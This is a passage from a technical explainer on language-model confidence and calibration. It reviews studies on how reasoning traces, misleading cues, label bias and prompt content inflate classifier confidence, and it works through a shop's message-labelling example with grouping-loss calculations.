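| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer mentions masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer in the reasoning trace recovered 94% of the loss. The mask didn't change the answers or the accuracy, so only the confidence scores can have changed. This is good evidence that, for short factual answers, most of the loss comes from the trace stating the answer.

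On MathVista, masking recovered only 21% of the loss, and random masking made the ranking worse. Welch and colleagues therefore suspect that masks break up the calculations behind the answer. A calculation can also imply its result without stating it. If a trace says 12 apples are shared among 4 children, hiding the number 3 does not hide the answer. The shop's traces could have the same problem, since a sentence like "the customer is clearly unhappy" points to COMPLAINT without containing the word.

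The effect is strongest when a model answers the same question repeatedly in one conversation. Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason about and answer each of 200 MathVista questions several times, with its earlier reasoning and answers still in context. From the second answer on, the answer's probability was close to 1. A developer who asks the model to think again should therefore not treat a higher second probability as confirmation.

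### The same rise in text-only models

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, looked for the effect in text-only questions. They tested seven models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with more than 15,000 questions across 57 subjects. Each model answered every question once directly and once after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in all seven models, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Wrong answers may have risen more partly because they started lower and had more room to rise.

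Better accuracy can hide the effect on calibration. With reasoning, the ECE rose in five models but fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Fu and colleagues kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so that accuracy was identical in both conditions. On those questions the ECE rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

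In subjects that need little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes, accuracy hardly changed or even fell, but confidence in wrong answers still rose. Sorting a shop's messages is probably more like these subjects than like math. It is also text classification, for which Merdjanovska and colleagues found that reasoning brought the AUROC of Qwen3-32B's label probability close to chance.

The score may still help detect some errors. Fu and colleagues describe one wrong answer that followed coherent but mistaken reasoning and had a probability of 94%, whereas answers that followed correct reasoning had probabilities above 99%. A threshold between the two would have caught this error, but a single example does not show how often that would work. The seven models also date from 2024 or earlier.

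### Does a model trust text because it appears to be its own?

Chat software marks text as coming from the user or the model, so a reasoning trace might raise confidence through its content or because it is marked as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, isolated the second effect. Using MMLU questions, they presented each of the four options as the answer, once in the user's turn and once in the model's. They then asked the model whether the answer was correct and computed the probability of "true".

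This probability was 0.158 higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's turn. The difference ranged from 0.070 for Qwen3 30B to 0.312 for Gemma 3 4B. At most one of the four options could be the model's own choice, so the position alone raised confidence, even in answers the model would not have given.

The measurement comes from a question asked after the answer, so it is not the label's token probability, and the test did not involve reasoning traces. A developer who asks a model to check its own labels could still use the second call to present COMPLAINT as a label that the user proposes. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, this change lowered the ECE by 0.098 on average, but by only 0.002 for Qwen3 4B.

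### A proof that assumes its result

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) tried to derive overconfidence from a simple model of reasoning. In their commitment model, a language model draws an initial hypothesis about the answer, writes a trace that depends on this hypothesis, and then gives its answer and a verbal confidence figure. They claim that confidence rises as the trace gets longer, even when the chance of being right stays the same.

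Their proof already assumes most of this claim. They assume that confidence never falls as the trace becomes more consistent with the hypothesis, and that average consistency never falls as the trace gets longer. They also assume that the answer is right exactly when the initial hypothesis was right, so the trace cannot correct an error or introduce one.

Even when all these assumptions hold, average confidence can fall as the trace gets longer. Suppose that each step supports the hypothesis with probability 0.8, independently of the others, that consistency is the share of supporting steps, and that confidence is the square of consistency. Average consistency is 0.8 at any length. After one step, confidence is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.80. After two steps, it is 1 with probability 0.64, 0.25 with probability 0.32 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.72.

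The experiment that accompanies the proof is inconclusive. Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions with four levels of reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most, so the reasoning did change which answers were right. For the longest traces, they report an ECE of 0.015 and an average confidence 0.245 above accuracy. These two figures cannot both be correct, because the ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy.

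The commitment model is still a useful picture of a trace in which the language model never reconsiders its initial hypothesis. All the uncertainty is in which hypothesis it samples, as it was in the 60/40 split between traces in the shop example. The probability of the final label cannot reflect that uncertainty, because the hypothesis has already been sampled by then.

### Where in the trace the answer settles

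If the label comes too late to show the model's uncertainty, an earlier point in the trace might show more of it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured when answers settle by cutting each trace after every sentence, making the model answer immediately, and recording the probability of its answer. The commitment boundary is their term for the sentence that raises this probability the most.

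The change was usually abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the biggest rise after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second biggest. It often came long before the end, after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test. Later sentences often expressed doubt or checked the result, but they hardly changed the probability of the answer. In traces like these, Kumaran's method would measure the probability well after the answer had settled, because it takes the reading at 95% of the trace.

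Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later sentences matter by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on a harder set of math problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the trace, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they left the first part intact and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95% of runs.

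These results cover only reasoning that corrected the model, because Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where the model would have been wrong without reasoning and where the trace raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. A confidently wrong trace might settle on its label earlier, later or more gradually. Their method could also locate the boundary in traces for the shop's mislabelled refund messages, but it needs a separate run of the model for every sentence.

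### Committed and persistent failures

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) asked whether the early part of a reasoning trace predicts errors better than the whole trace. They distinguished two patterns. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, and later tokens only add noise to the signal. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, so each further token helps predict the error.

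A trace that begins "The customer needed a refund, so something went wrong" and then gives only reasons for COMPLAINT would be a committed failure. A trace that compares the thanks with the faulty kettle until its last line and then ends with COMPLAINT would be a persistent failure.

Thoria and colleagues computed five measures of uncertainty for each token, such as the gap between the two most probable tokens. They took the average and the maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and again over the whole trace. For each window, they trained a simple classifier on the ten resulting numbers to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

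They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the classifier flags. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the model's error rate. The gain from an early window is its PR-AUC minus that of the whole trace.

They applied this to 23 configurations, most of which paired one model with one test of math, science or programming. They classed 14 as committed and 9 as persistent. In the committed group, the best early window had a pooled gain of 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020). One of the clearest cases was Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, where the PR-AUC was 0.430 using the first 256 tokens and 0.374 using the whole trace.

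As evidence that the pattern is real, Thoria and colleagues report that all 14 committed configurations had a positive gain, with a p-value of 0.00006 in a sign test. This test is circular, because they classed a configuration as committed only if its best early window had a positive gain. This definition guaranteed a result of 14 out of 14, and the p-value is one half to the power of 14.

In their broader test, 20 of the 23 configurations went in the predicted direction, but this count includes the same 14. Only six of the nine persistent configurations did. Chance alone would produce six or more out of nine about a quarter of the time, and these configurations were also classified partly by their gains.

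Choosing the best of several windows also inflates the gain, since one of them may come out ahead by luck. Thoria and colleagues also list the gains for each window separately. At each of the four shortest windows, the early part beat the whole trace in only 11 to 13 of the 23 configurations, about what we would expect by chance. A fair test would choose the window using half of the questions and measure the gain on the other half, in all 23 configurations. Without such a test, the pooled gain of 0.013 is weak evidence that early tokens carry a better signal.

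Early uncertainty also did much worse than resampling. On graduate-level science questions, the measures from a single trace had a PR-AUC of about 0.42, compared with about 0.78 for the agreement rate over 15 runs, even though agreement cannot reveal an error the model repeats every time. Combining the two added 0.026 to 0.045, but the confidence intervals included zero.

### Early confidence as a sign of a shortcut

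Early confidence can be a warning sign of shortcut reasoning, in which a model gets its answer from a hint and then writes a plausible derivation for it. To study this, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible answers after each step of a reasoning trace. They then took the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when the probabilities become concentrated sooner.

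The researchers added the shortcuts themselves. In one condition, the prompt included a claim that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. In another, they trained the model on math problems whose index number was also the answer, so that it learned to copy the index. They counted a trace as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it.

On math problems with the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the area separated shortcut traces from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.784 for the professor's hint and 0.874 for the index number. On programming tasks, the AUROCs were 0.637 and 0.774. Having GPT-4o judge the written reasoning was less effective. With the index number, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.622, compared with 0.904 for the confidence curve.

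The word "refund" might act like such a hint in the shop's messages. However, Zhang and colleagues used only difficult math problems, on which a model that doesn't rely on a hint should take a while to become confident. Most of the shop's messages are easy, so the model should become confident in their labels right away. An early rise in confidence would therefore flag many correct labels along with the shortcuts.

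It also conflicts with the usual rule that low confidence means a likely error. A filter that sends uncertain traces to staff would miss the shortcuts, and one that sends the most confident traces would miss messages that were hard for the model. A developer with labelled examples could test which rule works on each kind of message.

### How much of the signal is trace length?

Any score that covers a whole trace may partly measure the trace's length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, examined a popular method that scores a trace by its lowest average confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. Mallappa sampled 16 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for each of 500 math problems, and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem.

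| Score | AUROC on MATH500 | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Trace length, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Counting tokens worked better than the confidence score on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. Once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, the rest was no better than chance.

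The reason is partly statistical. A longer trace gives the average more chances to drift downward, so its minimum tends to be lower even if the model is no less certain overall. Mallappa confirmed this within single traces on MATH500. As the portion examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the minimum fell by 0.74, but by only 0.15 after Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which removes slow drifts while keeping the same values.

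The result comes from one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. It also concerns the trace rather than the label, whose probability is not a minimum over thousands of tokens. But it does affect the comparison by Thoria and colleagues, because an early window covers the same number of tokens in every trace that is long enough, while the maximum over a whole trace covers more tokens in a longer one. They removed the text after the final answer to limit this problem, but the traces still differed in length.

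The shop can also use trace length as a simple baseline. If its model reasons before labelling, a developer can rank a few hundred labelled messages by the number of tokens in the trace and compute the AUROC. If a confidence score's AUROC is no higher, it is not worth collecting logprobs for.

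## Why can a model be confident and wrong on a whole class of inputs?

Even without a reasoning trace to raise its score, a model can be confidently wrong, and its wrong labels often come in groups. The shop's model gives COMPLAINT a label confidence of about 0.95 on nearly every message that thanks the staff for a refund. These messages form a subgroup, a set of inputs that share a describable property. The mistake is a systematic error, a wrong answer that recurs across a subgroup for the same reason.

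### How one word can produce a score of 0.95

A calculation with odds shows how this can happen. Odds of 3 to 1 for COMPLAINT mean a probability of 3/4. By Bayes' rule, each clue in a message multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the clue is in complaints divided by how common it is in other messages.

Suppose that in the data the model learned from, the word "refund" appears in 57% of complaints and 1% of other messages, a ratio of 57 to 1. Expressions of thanks appear in 10% of complaints and 30% of other messages, a ratio of 1 to 3. If the two labels are equally common, the odds start at 1 to 1, and a message with both clues gets

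$$\frac{1}{1}\times\frac{57}{1}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{19}{1},\qquad P(\text{COMPLAINT})=\frac{19}{20}=0.95$$

Multiplying the ratios assumes that "refund" is as informative in messages that give thanks as it is elsewhere, which is false in the shop's inbox. Some customers thank the shop for a refund they have received, and others write "Thanks in advance for sorting out my refund, which is now three weeks late". Suppose the word is equally common in thank-you messages that are complaints and in those that are not. Its ratio within this subgroup is then 1 to 1, so the odds of a complaint are 1 to 3 and the correct probability is 0.25. The model labels all of these messages COMPLAINT at 0.95, and three out of four labels are wrong.

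"Refund" is a misleading cue here because it went with a label in the training data but doesn't indicate that label in this subgroup. In a neural network, the gap between two labels' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them, although the network doesn't store a table of ratios. In this example, "refund" adds 4.04 to the gap and the thanks subtract 1.10, which leaves 2.94, or odds of 19 to 1.

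The error repeats because every message in the subgroup contains the same word. The confidence stays high because the score is calculated from the learned ratios without accounting for the chance that one of them doesn't apply. If there were an even chance that the ratio for "refund" didn't apply to a particular message, accounting for this would give a score of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.60, low enough for the shop's filter to send the message to staff.

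A large model can learn that "refund" indicates something different in a message that also expresses thanks, but learning this reduces the overall log loss only slightly when such messages are rare in training. Lowering the score from 0.95 to 0.25 cuts the average loss on these messages from 2.26 to 0.56. If they make up one in 1,000 training messages, the average loss over all messages falls by only 0.0017. They might make up a much larger share of the messages the shop receives, for example after a product recall.

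Confident errors are not necessarily unstable. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, measured how much small perturbations changed a model's internal activations on two-option factual questions. The activations were not clearly more sensitive for overconfident errors than for confident correct answers.

### Unknown unknowns

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls a classifier's low-confidence errors known unknowns and its high-confidence errors unknown unknowns. If only predictions below a confidence threshold go to staff, they will see the known unknowns but miss the unknown unknowns.

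They illustrate this with a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Color alone separates the two animals in these pictures, so the classifier may ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. The training pictures include no white dogs, so nothing in them limits how much white fur can raise the odds of "cat".

A gap in the training data affects every input that falls into it, so Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that unknown unknowns cluster. Earlier work supports this assumption, and they build their search method on it. They also assume that the available features can describe the cluster. A search based on words could find messages that contain both "thank" and "refund", but it would have trouble with sarcasm. They tested their method on text classification and on images.

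An unknown unknown can also be an isolated mistake. For a whole subgroup to be misclassified at high confidence, something must shift all of its scores in the same direction. The cause can be a learned correlation, a general bias toward one label, misleading material in the prompt, or a labelling rule that the model applies differently from how the user meant it.

### A correlation that reverses in the subgroup

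In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested a well-known misleading cue on five language models fine-tuned to return probabilities over fixed options without writing text. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In ordinary data, a second sentence that only repeats words from the first usually follows from it. HANS, a test designed to break this pattern, includes pairs such as "The clerk near the manager laughed" and "The manager laughed". Delaunay used 300 HANS pairs, and in half of them the second sentence did not follow.

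The smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, was less accurate on HANS than on ordinary pairs (0.663 against 0.863), but its mean confidence was higher (0.876 against 0.848). Part of the rise in confidence may be because HANS had two answer options and the ordinary pairs had three. The errors were concentrated on the 150 HANS pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first. About 101 of the 300 HANS answers were wrong, so accuracy on those 150 pairs could have been as low as 33%. The AUROC of the top probability was also lower on HANS, at 0.677 against 0.843.

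The four larger models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, classified 89% to 94% of the HANS pairs correctly, with ECEs between 0.030 and 0.087. This cue seldom misled them, but HANS has been public since 2019, and newer models may have learned its patterns, unlike those in one shop's inbox. Delaunay also read single-token logprobs from Gemma4-8B, an ordinary chat model. Its ECE was 0.144 on HANS but 0.286 on the ordinary pairs, so word overlap cannot be the main reason for its poor calibration.

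Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled the strength of a cue directly. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models on their profiles. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. As $\rho$ rose, false answers became harder to detect from token probabilities, logit entropy or the model's activations. The researchers also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, and these models refused less often at high $\rho$. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

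Suppose there are ten possible birth cities and $\rho$ is 0.9. The city that goes with a surname is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91. A model with no other information about a person can give that city a probability of 0.91 and be perfectly calibrated over the whole population. It gives the same probability to that city for the 9% of people born elsewhere, and its answer is wrong for all of them.

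Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models, using factual questions from SimpleQA. To estimate the strength of an association, they counted how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Both verbal confidence and the agreement rate over ten runs rose with this overlap. For the two smaller models, most detection methods were barely better than chance where the overlap was greatest. This part of the study is correlational, and names that often appear together may differ in other ways, such as how famous they are. It also used open questions rather than classification tasks.

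*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) describes such errors in medical imaging as a calibration problem. Ordinary training calibrates a classifier to the share of sick patients in each group of the training data. Suppose 90% of the training X-rays with a chest tube came from sick patients. The classifier then in effect starts at odds of 9 to 1 that any patient with a tube is sick, which is too high at a hospital where only half of such patients are.

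Kina and Petersen recalibrated a trained network so that both groups started from the same prevalence. In the group where the cue pointed the wrong way, the AUROC for detecting the disease rose from 0.23, far below chance, to 0.73. The network had therefore already extracted much of the necessary information but weighted the cue too heavily. If language models behave similarly, a separate correction for thank-you messages might help the shop, but someone would first have to identify the subgroup.

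### Subtypes that were missing from the training data

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured something close to the white-dog problem. They trained image classifiers on some subtypes of each broad category and tested them on others. For example, a classifier might learn "animal" from birds and cats, then have to classify a deer. Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy on the unseen subtypes was between 30% and 70%, while mean confidence was between 64% and 90%.

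The table shows results for one network, ResNet-50. For the control in the last column, Su and colleagues damaged pictures of familiar subtypes with blur, noise and similar effects until accuracy fell by the same amount.

| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence, seen → unseen | Confidence lost to image damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 18.6 points |
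| Living things, 17 categories | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 19.0 points |
| Objects, 26 categories | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 23.1 points |
| Species, 25 orders | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 8.3 points |

For the same loss of accuracy, image damage lowered confidence by an average of 17.3 points across the four datasets, while unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9. A drop in confidence is therefore a better warning of a damaged image than of an unfamiliar kind of object. On unseen subtypes, confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROC falling by 0.15 to 0.18 on most datasets and by 0.05 on the species dataset. Recalibrating on familiar subtypes reduced the calibration gap but did not close it.

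These percentages should not be applied to language models. Su and colleagues trained their main networks from scratch, and networks already trained on a large image collection were still overconfident, but less so. A large language model has been trained on far more varied data, including thank-you notes. A small classifier trained only on a shop's old messages is more like the networks in the study. But language models also use a softmax, which divides all the probability among the known options, however unfamiliar the input.

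### A preference for one label

A model can favor a label before it reads a message, perhaps because the word is common or comes first in the list of options. Suppose the shop's model gives COMPLAINT odds of 9 to 1 on a blank message. A message with no evidence for or against that label, such as "Order 5512", is then labeled COMPLAINT with probability 0.90. A simple thank-you with no mention of a refund multiplies the odds by 1/3, which still leaves COMPLAINT at 3 to 1, or 0.75. The errors mostly affect short and vague messages, which contain too little evidence to outweigh the model's initial preference.

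A common correction is to run the model on content-free inputs such as "N/A" and divide each label's probability on the real input by its probability on the content-free ones. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this to multi-token labels by first normalizing for length. For "Order 5512", the correction gives 0.90/0.90 for COMPLAINT and 0.10/0.10 for OTHER, so both labels get 0.5 once the ratios are rescaled to sum to 1.

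The correction would not help with the refund messages. The calculation that led to 0.95 started with odds of 1 to 1, so a blank message would get 0.5 for each label and the division would change nothing. A blank message is a quick test for label preference, but a model can pass it and still be misled by a cue.

Shuffling the options reveals a model's preference for a position in the list. When Delaunay did this on 450 inputs, Tev1-0.8B changed 11.1% of its answers and Tev1-4B changed 2.9%. One model with 9 billion parameters changed 0.7%, and another of the same size changed none.

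In the extreme case, a model gives almost every input the same label. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tests standard corrections for this, mainly on models that can fill in text in any order instead of from left to right. It counts a collapse as repaired when the share of positive labels is between 20% and 80%. A model repaired by that standard uses both labels but may still assign them to the wrong inputs.

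### Misleading material in the prompt

The prompt can contain a misleading cue. Suppose the shop's web form puts the heading "Complaints and returns" above every message, and this heading multiplies the odds of COMPLAINT by 20. A message of simple thanks sent by email has a COMPLAINT probability of 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. The same message sent through the form has odds of 20 × 1/3 = 6.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.87.

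Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested how false passages affect question answering. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two datasets that come with supporting passages, and had a language model rewrite the passages to be plausible but wrong. Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each question 15 times with no passage, with the correct one and with the false one.

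False passages often made the models consistently wrong. Zhou and colleagues selected questions that a model had answered correctly more than 60% of the time without a passage and less than 40% of the time with a false one. On these questions, uncertainty was usually lower for the wrong answers than for the earlier right ones, and it varied less. They show this only in plots, so the size of the effect is unclear.

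Their uncertainty measure also differs from token probability. It is $K/\sum_k (a_k+1)$, where $a_1$ to $a_K$ are the $K$ largest logits. If $K = 2$ and the two largest logits are 5 and 3, the uncertainty is 2/10 = 0.20. Adding 10 to every logit reduces it to 2/30 = 0.07 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The plots also cover only the most certain tokens of each answer.

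One of the paper's examples does allow a comparison of probabilities. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked who the US president was, without a passage, the token "Joe" led the next most likely token by 4.75 logits, or odds of about 116 to 1. When the prompt claimed that someone called Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, the first token of "Oliver" led by 13.24 logits, or about 560,000 to 1. The model was more confident in the invented name than in the answer it gave without a passage, but the prompt supported that name, and the score does not measure whether the prompt is true.

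An earlier question can mislead a classifier. When Delaunay put a related multiple-choice question about the same text before a yes/no question, Tev1-0.8B changed 22.4% of its yes/no answers. It changed 0.9% when the yes/no question came first, and also 0.9% with an unrelated question about whether the text was in English. With the related question first, the larger Tev1-4B changed only 0.2%, but Clef-Flash-9B changed 13.1%, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem. A shop that asks "Does the customer mention a problem?" before asking for the label could be raising the score for COMPLAINT.

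Labelled examples in the prompt have a similar influence. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) added the most similar training examples to each prompt. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, this raised Mistral-7B's F1 score from 0.548 to 0.774. On the two tasks that gained most, taking the most common label among those examples achieved 74–93% of the improvement without a language model. Changing the labels on the same examples changed the model's answers. If a clerk once filed several messages thanking the company for a refund under COMPLAINT, a system like this would retrieve those mislabelled examples for every new message of the same kind.

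### A labelling rule that the model reads differently

Suppose the shop defines a complaint as a message from a customer who still wants something put right, while the model treats any message about a faulty product as a complaint. The model labels "The first kettle leaked, but you replaced it the same day, thank you" as COMPLAINT. The label is correct under the model's rule, and a probability of 0.97 may be well justified. The shop counts the label as an error, and the model will repeat that error on every message about a product fault that staff have already resolved.

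Differences in how a category is defined are easy to overlook because ordinary words have several reasonable definitions. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the rules that four research projects use to identify protests in news reports. One project requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, while another sets no minimum and includes such violence. The correct label for a report of angry young people smashing shop windows therefore depends on the project. A human annotator would probably ask which rule to use, but a language model can return a plausible label from the word "protest" alone. In simulations, using a more accurate model did not remove the bias caused by an incomplete definition.

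Writing out a label's definition helps only if the model follows it. Mishra and colleagues tested this by giving each label the definition of a different one. On reports of US protests, Mistral-7B chose the label that fitted the new definitions in 10.75% of cases and the original label in 55.80%. Fine-tuning on human-labelled examples made models choose the original label more often in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points, and reliably improved how well they followed the new definitions in only one.

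Both fine-tuned models were small, and the definitions contradicted the label names, so newer models with sensible definitions may do better. The experiment also didn't record confidence. But it shows that high accuracy can come from familiar label names, and a model that relies on them may be wrong wherever the shop's definition differs from the usual meaning of COMPLAINT.

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to detect toxic messages in five datasets and recorded their verbal confidence. They replaced each dataset's definition with related ones from elsewhere. Some were narrower, such as hate speech that targets a group, and others were broader, such as any disruptive behavior in a game.

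| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Shift in share of positive labels | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | reference | 88.1% |
| Hate speech on Twitter | 78.5% | −12.1 points | 88.1% |
| Hate speech in Fox News comments | 82.6% | −7.2 points | 90.6% |
| Toxicity in games | 76.4% | +13.1 points | 88.5% |

Unlike Mistral-7B in the test with reassigned definitions, these models responded to the definitions, perhaps because the definitions were plausible readings of the task. But their confidence did not show which definition was wrong. The small change in accuracy is weak evidence for this, because accuracy fell by at most 5.6 points and even a perfect confidence score would have dropped only slightly on average. The shift in labels is better evidence, because the Twitter definition moved many messages to the other label while average confidence stayed at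 88.1%. Casanova and colleagues conclude that the confidence applies to the answer under the given instructions, not to whether the instructions are right. Token probabilities are also conditional on the prompt, so the same should hold for them, but this study did not measure them.

If two models make the same mistakes, the problem may be in the rule. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a Gemma model moved 21 documents from the category CREDIT-SHARING into two others, and a Llama model gave 16 of them the same wrong label. This suggests a problem in the written definitions or the reference labels, although two models can also rely on the same misleading cue.

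Clarifying the definition in a prompt corrects confident errors less often than uncertain ones. Casanova and colleagues added definitions, examples or both to prompts that had only named the task. This corrected 51.8% of errors with a verbal confidence between 60% and 70%, but only 20.8% of those above 90%. New instructions can also make correct answers wrong. Under a substituted definition, Mistral-Small-24B had both the highest rate of corrected errors, at 73.7%, and the highest rate of correct answers made wrong, at 21.0%. At the model's starting accuracy of 78%, the corrections and new errors would almost exactly cancel out.

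## Why can good overall calibration hide a failing subgroup?

A model's scores can match its accuracy over a whole inbox and still be far too high on one kind of message. Suppose the shop's model gives 10,000 messages a label confidence of 0.95. Of these, 500 thank the shop for a refund, and the model sorts only 125 of those 500 correctly.

| Messages scored 0.95 | Number | Correct | Accuracy | Accuracy minus score |
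|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you messages | 500 | 125 | 25.0% | −0.700 |
| All the rest | 9,500 | 9,375 | 98.7% | +0.037 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95.0% | 0 |

The model is perfectly calibrated at this score because 95% of the labels are right, so the point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal and the ECE is zero. But the thank-you messages, 5% of the total, account for 375 of the 500 wrong labels. The model is overconfident by 0.700 on these 500 messages and underconfident by 0.0368 on the other 9,500. The gaps cancel in the overall average because 500 × 0.700 and 9,500 × 0.0368 both come to 350.

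Real models show the same pattern. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) found that LLaMA-65B's ECE on the whole MMLU test was lower than its ECE on most of the 57 subjects. Some of that difference is noise, because each subject has far fewer questions than the full test, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. But Li and colleagues also found the pattern on XNLI, where the samples are larger.

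Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored each answer by its consistency with repeated samples. The overall reliability curve was close to the diagonal, but calibration was very poor for questions about Indian and Chinese people, while it was satisfactory for those about American and French people.

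### Why remapping the score doesn't help

The usual corrections for poor calibration adjust each score without using the message's content. Temperature scaling fits a single temperature on labelled examples, and a temperature of 2 would lower 0.95 to 0.81 for all 10,000 messages. Isotonic regression, the kind of mapping that Circo fitted, would leave 0.95 unchanged because it already matches the overall accuracy. A threshold also treats all the messages alike, accepting every one at 0.90 and rejecting every one at 0.96.

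With two labels, all three methods use only the label confidence, which is the same for both groups. With three or more labels, temperature scaling also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels, but not on whether the message contains a thank-you. In a real inbox the scores would vary, and remapping would help only to the extent that thank-you messages scored differently from the rest.

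Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a way to measure the error that remains. Let $S$ be the score of a message, and let $Y$ be 1 if its label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $C$ be the accuracy among all messages with that score, and $Q$ the chance that the label is right for this particular kind of message. The mean squared error of the score, known as the Brier score, has three parts:

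$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

The grouping loss comes from giving the same score to messages with different chances of being right. If $Q$ is 0.25 for every thank-you message and 0.987 for every other message, the grouping loss is 0.05 × 0.700² + 0.95 × 0.0368² = 0.0258. The calibration loss is zero and the irreducible loss is 0.0217, so the grouping loss is more than half of the total loss of 0.0475.

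Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no remapping of the score can reduce the grouping loss. A remapping can increase the grouping loss if it gives the same score to messages that used to have different ones. The only loss that remapping can reduce is the calibration loss, which is already zero in this example.

Nobody can observe $Q$ for a single message, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take inputs with similar scores, split them into regions using the network's internal activations, and compare accuracy between the regions. They choose the split using one half of the data and measure accuracy on the other. In the shop's case, separating thank-you messages from the rest would recover the full 0.0258, while a split by day of the week would recover almost nothing. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the split missed the relevant groups.

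They applied this to BART, a language model they had fine-tuned on five of the ten topics in a set of Yahoo Answers questions. They found grouping loss on the five unseen topics, both before and after isotonic regression, but no evidence of it on the five familiar topics. This suggests that hidden groups are more likely when a shop's messages differ from the training data.

The grouping loss is also an average, so it can be small even when one group is poorly calibrated. For Mistral-7B's answers about birth dates, Chen and colleagues estimated a grouping loss of only 0.0021, although calibration was poor for some nationalities.

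### Calibration within groups

If the shop already suspects a problem with thank-you messages, it can check them separately. A model is calibrated within a group if, at every score, the share of messages in that group it labels correctly matches the score. To check this, the shop must know in advance which messages belong to the group and have the true labels for a sample of them. In the example, the model fails the check because only 25% of the thank-you messages scored 0.95 are labeled correctly.

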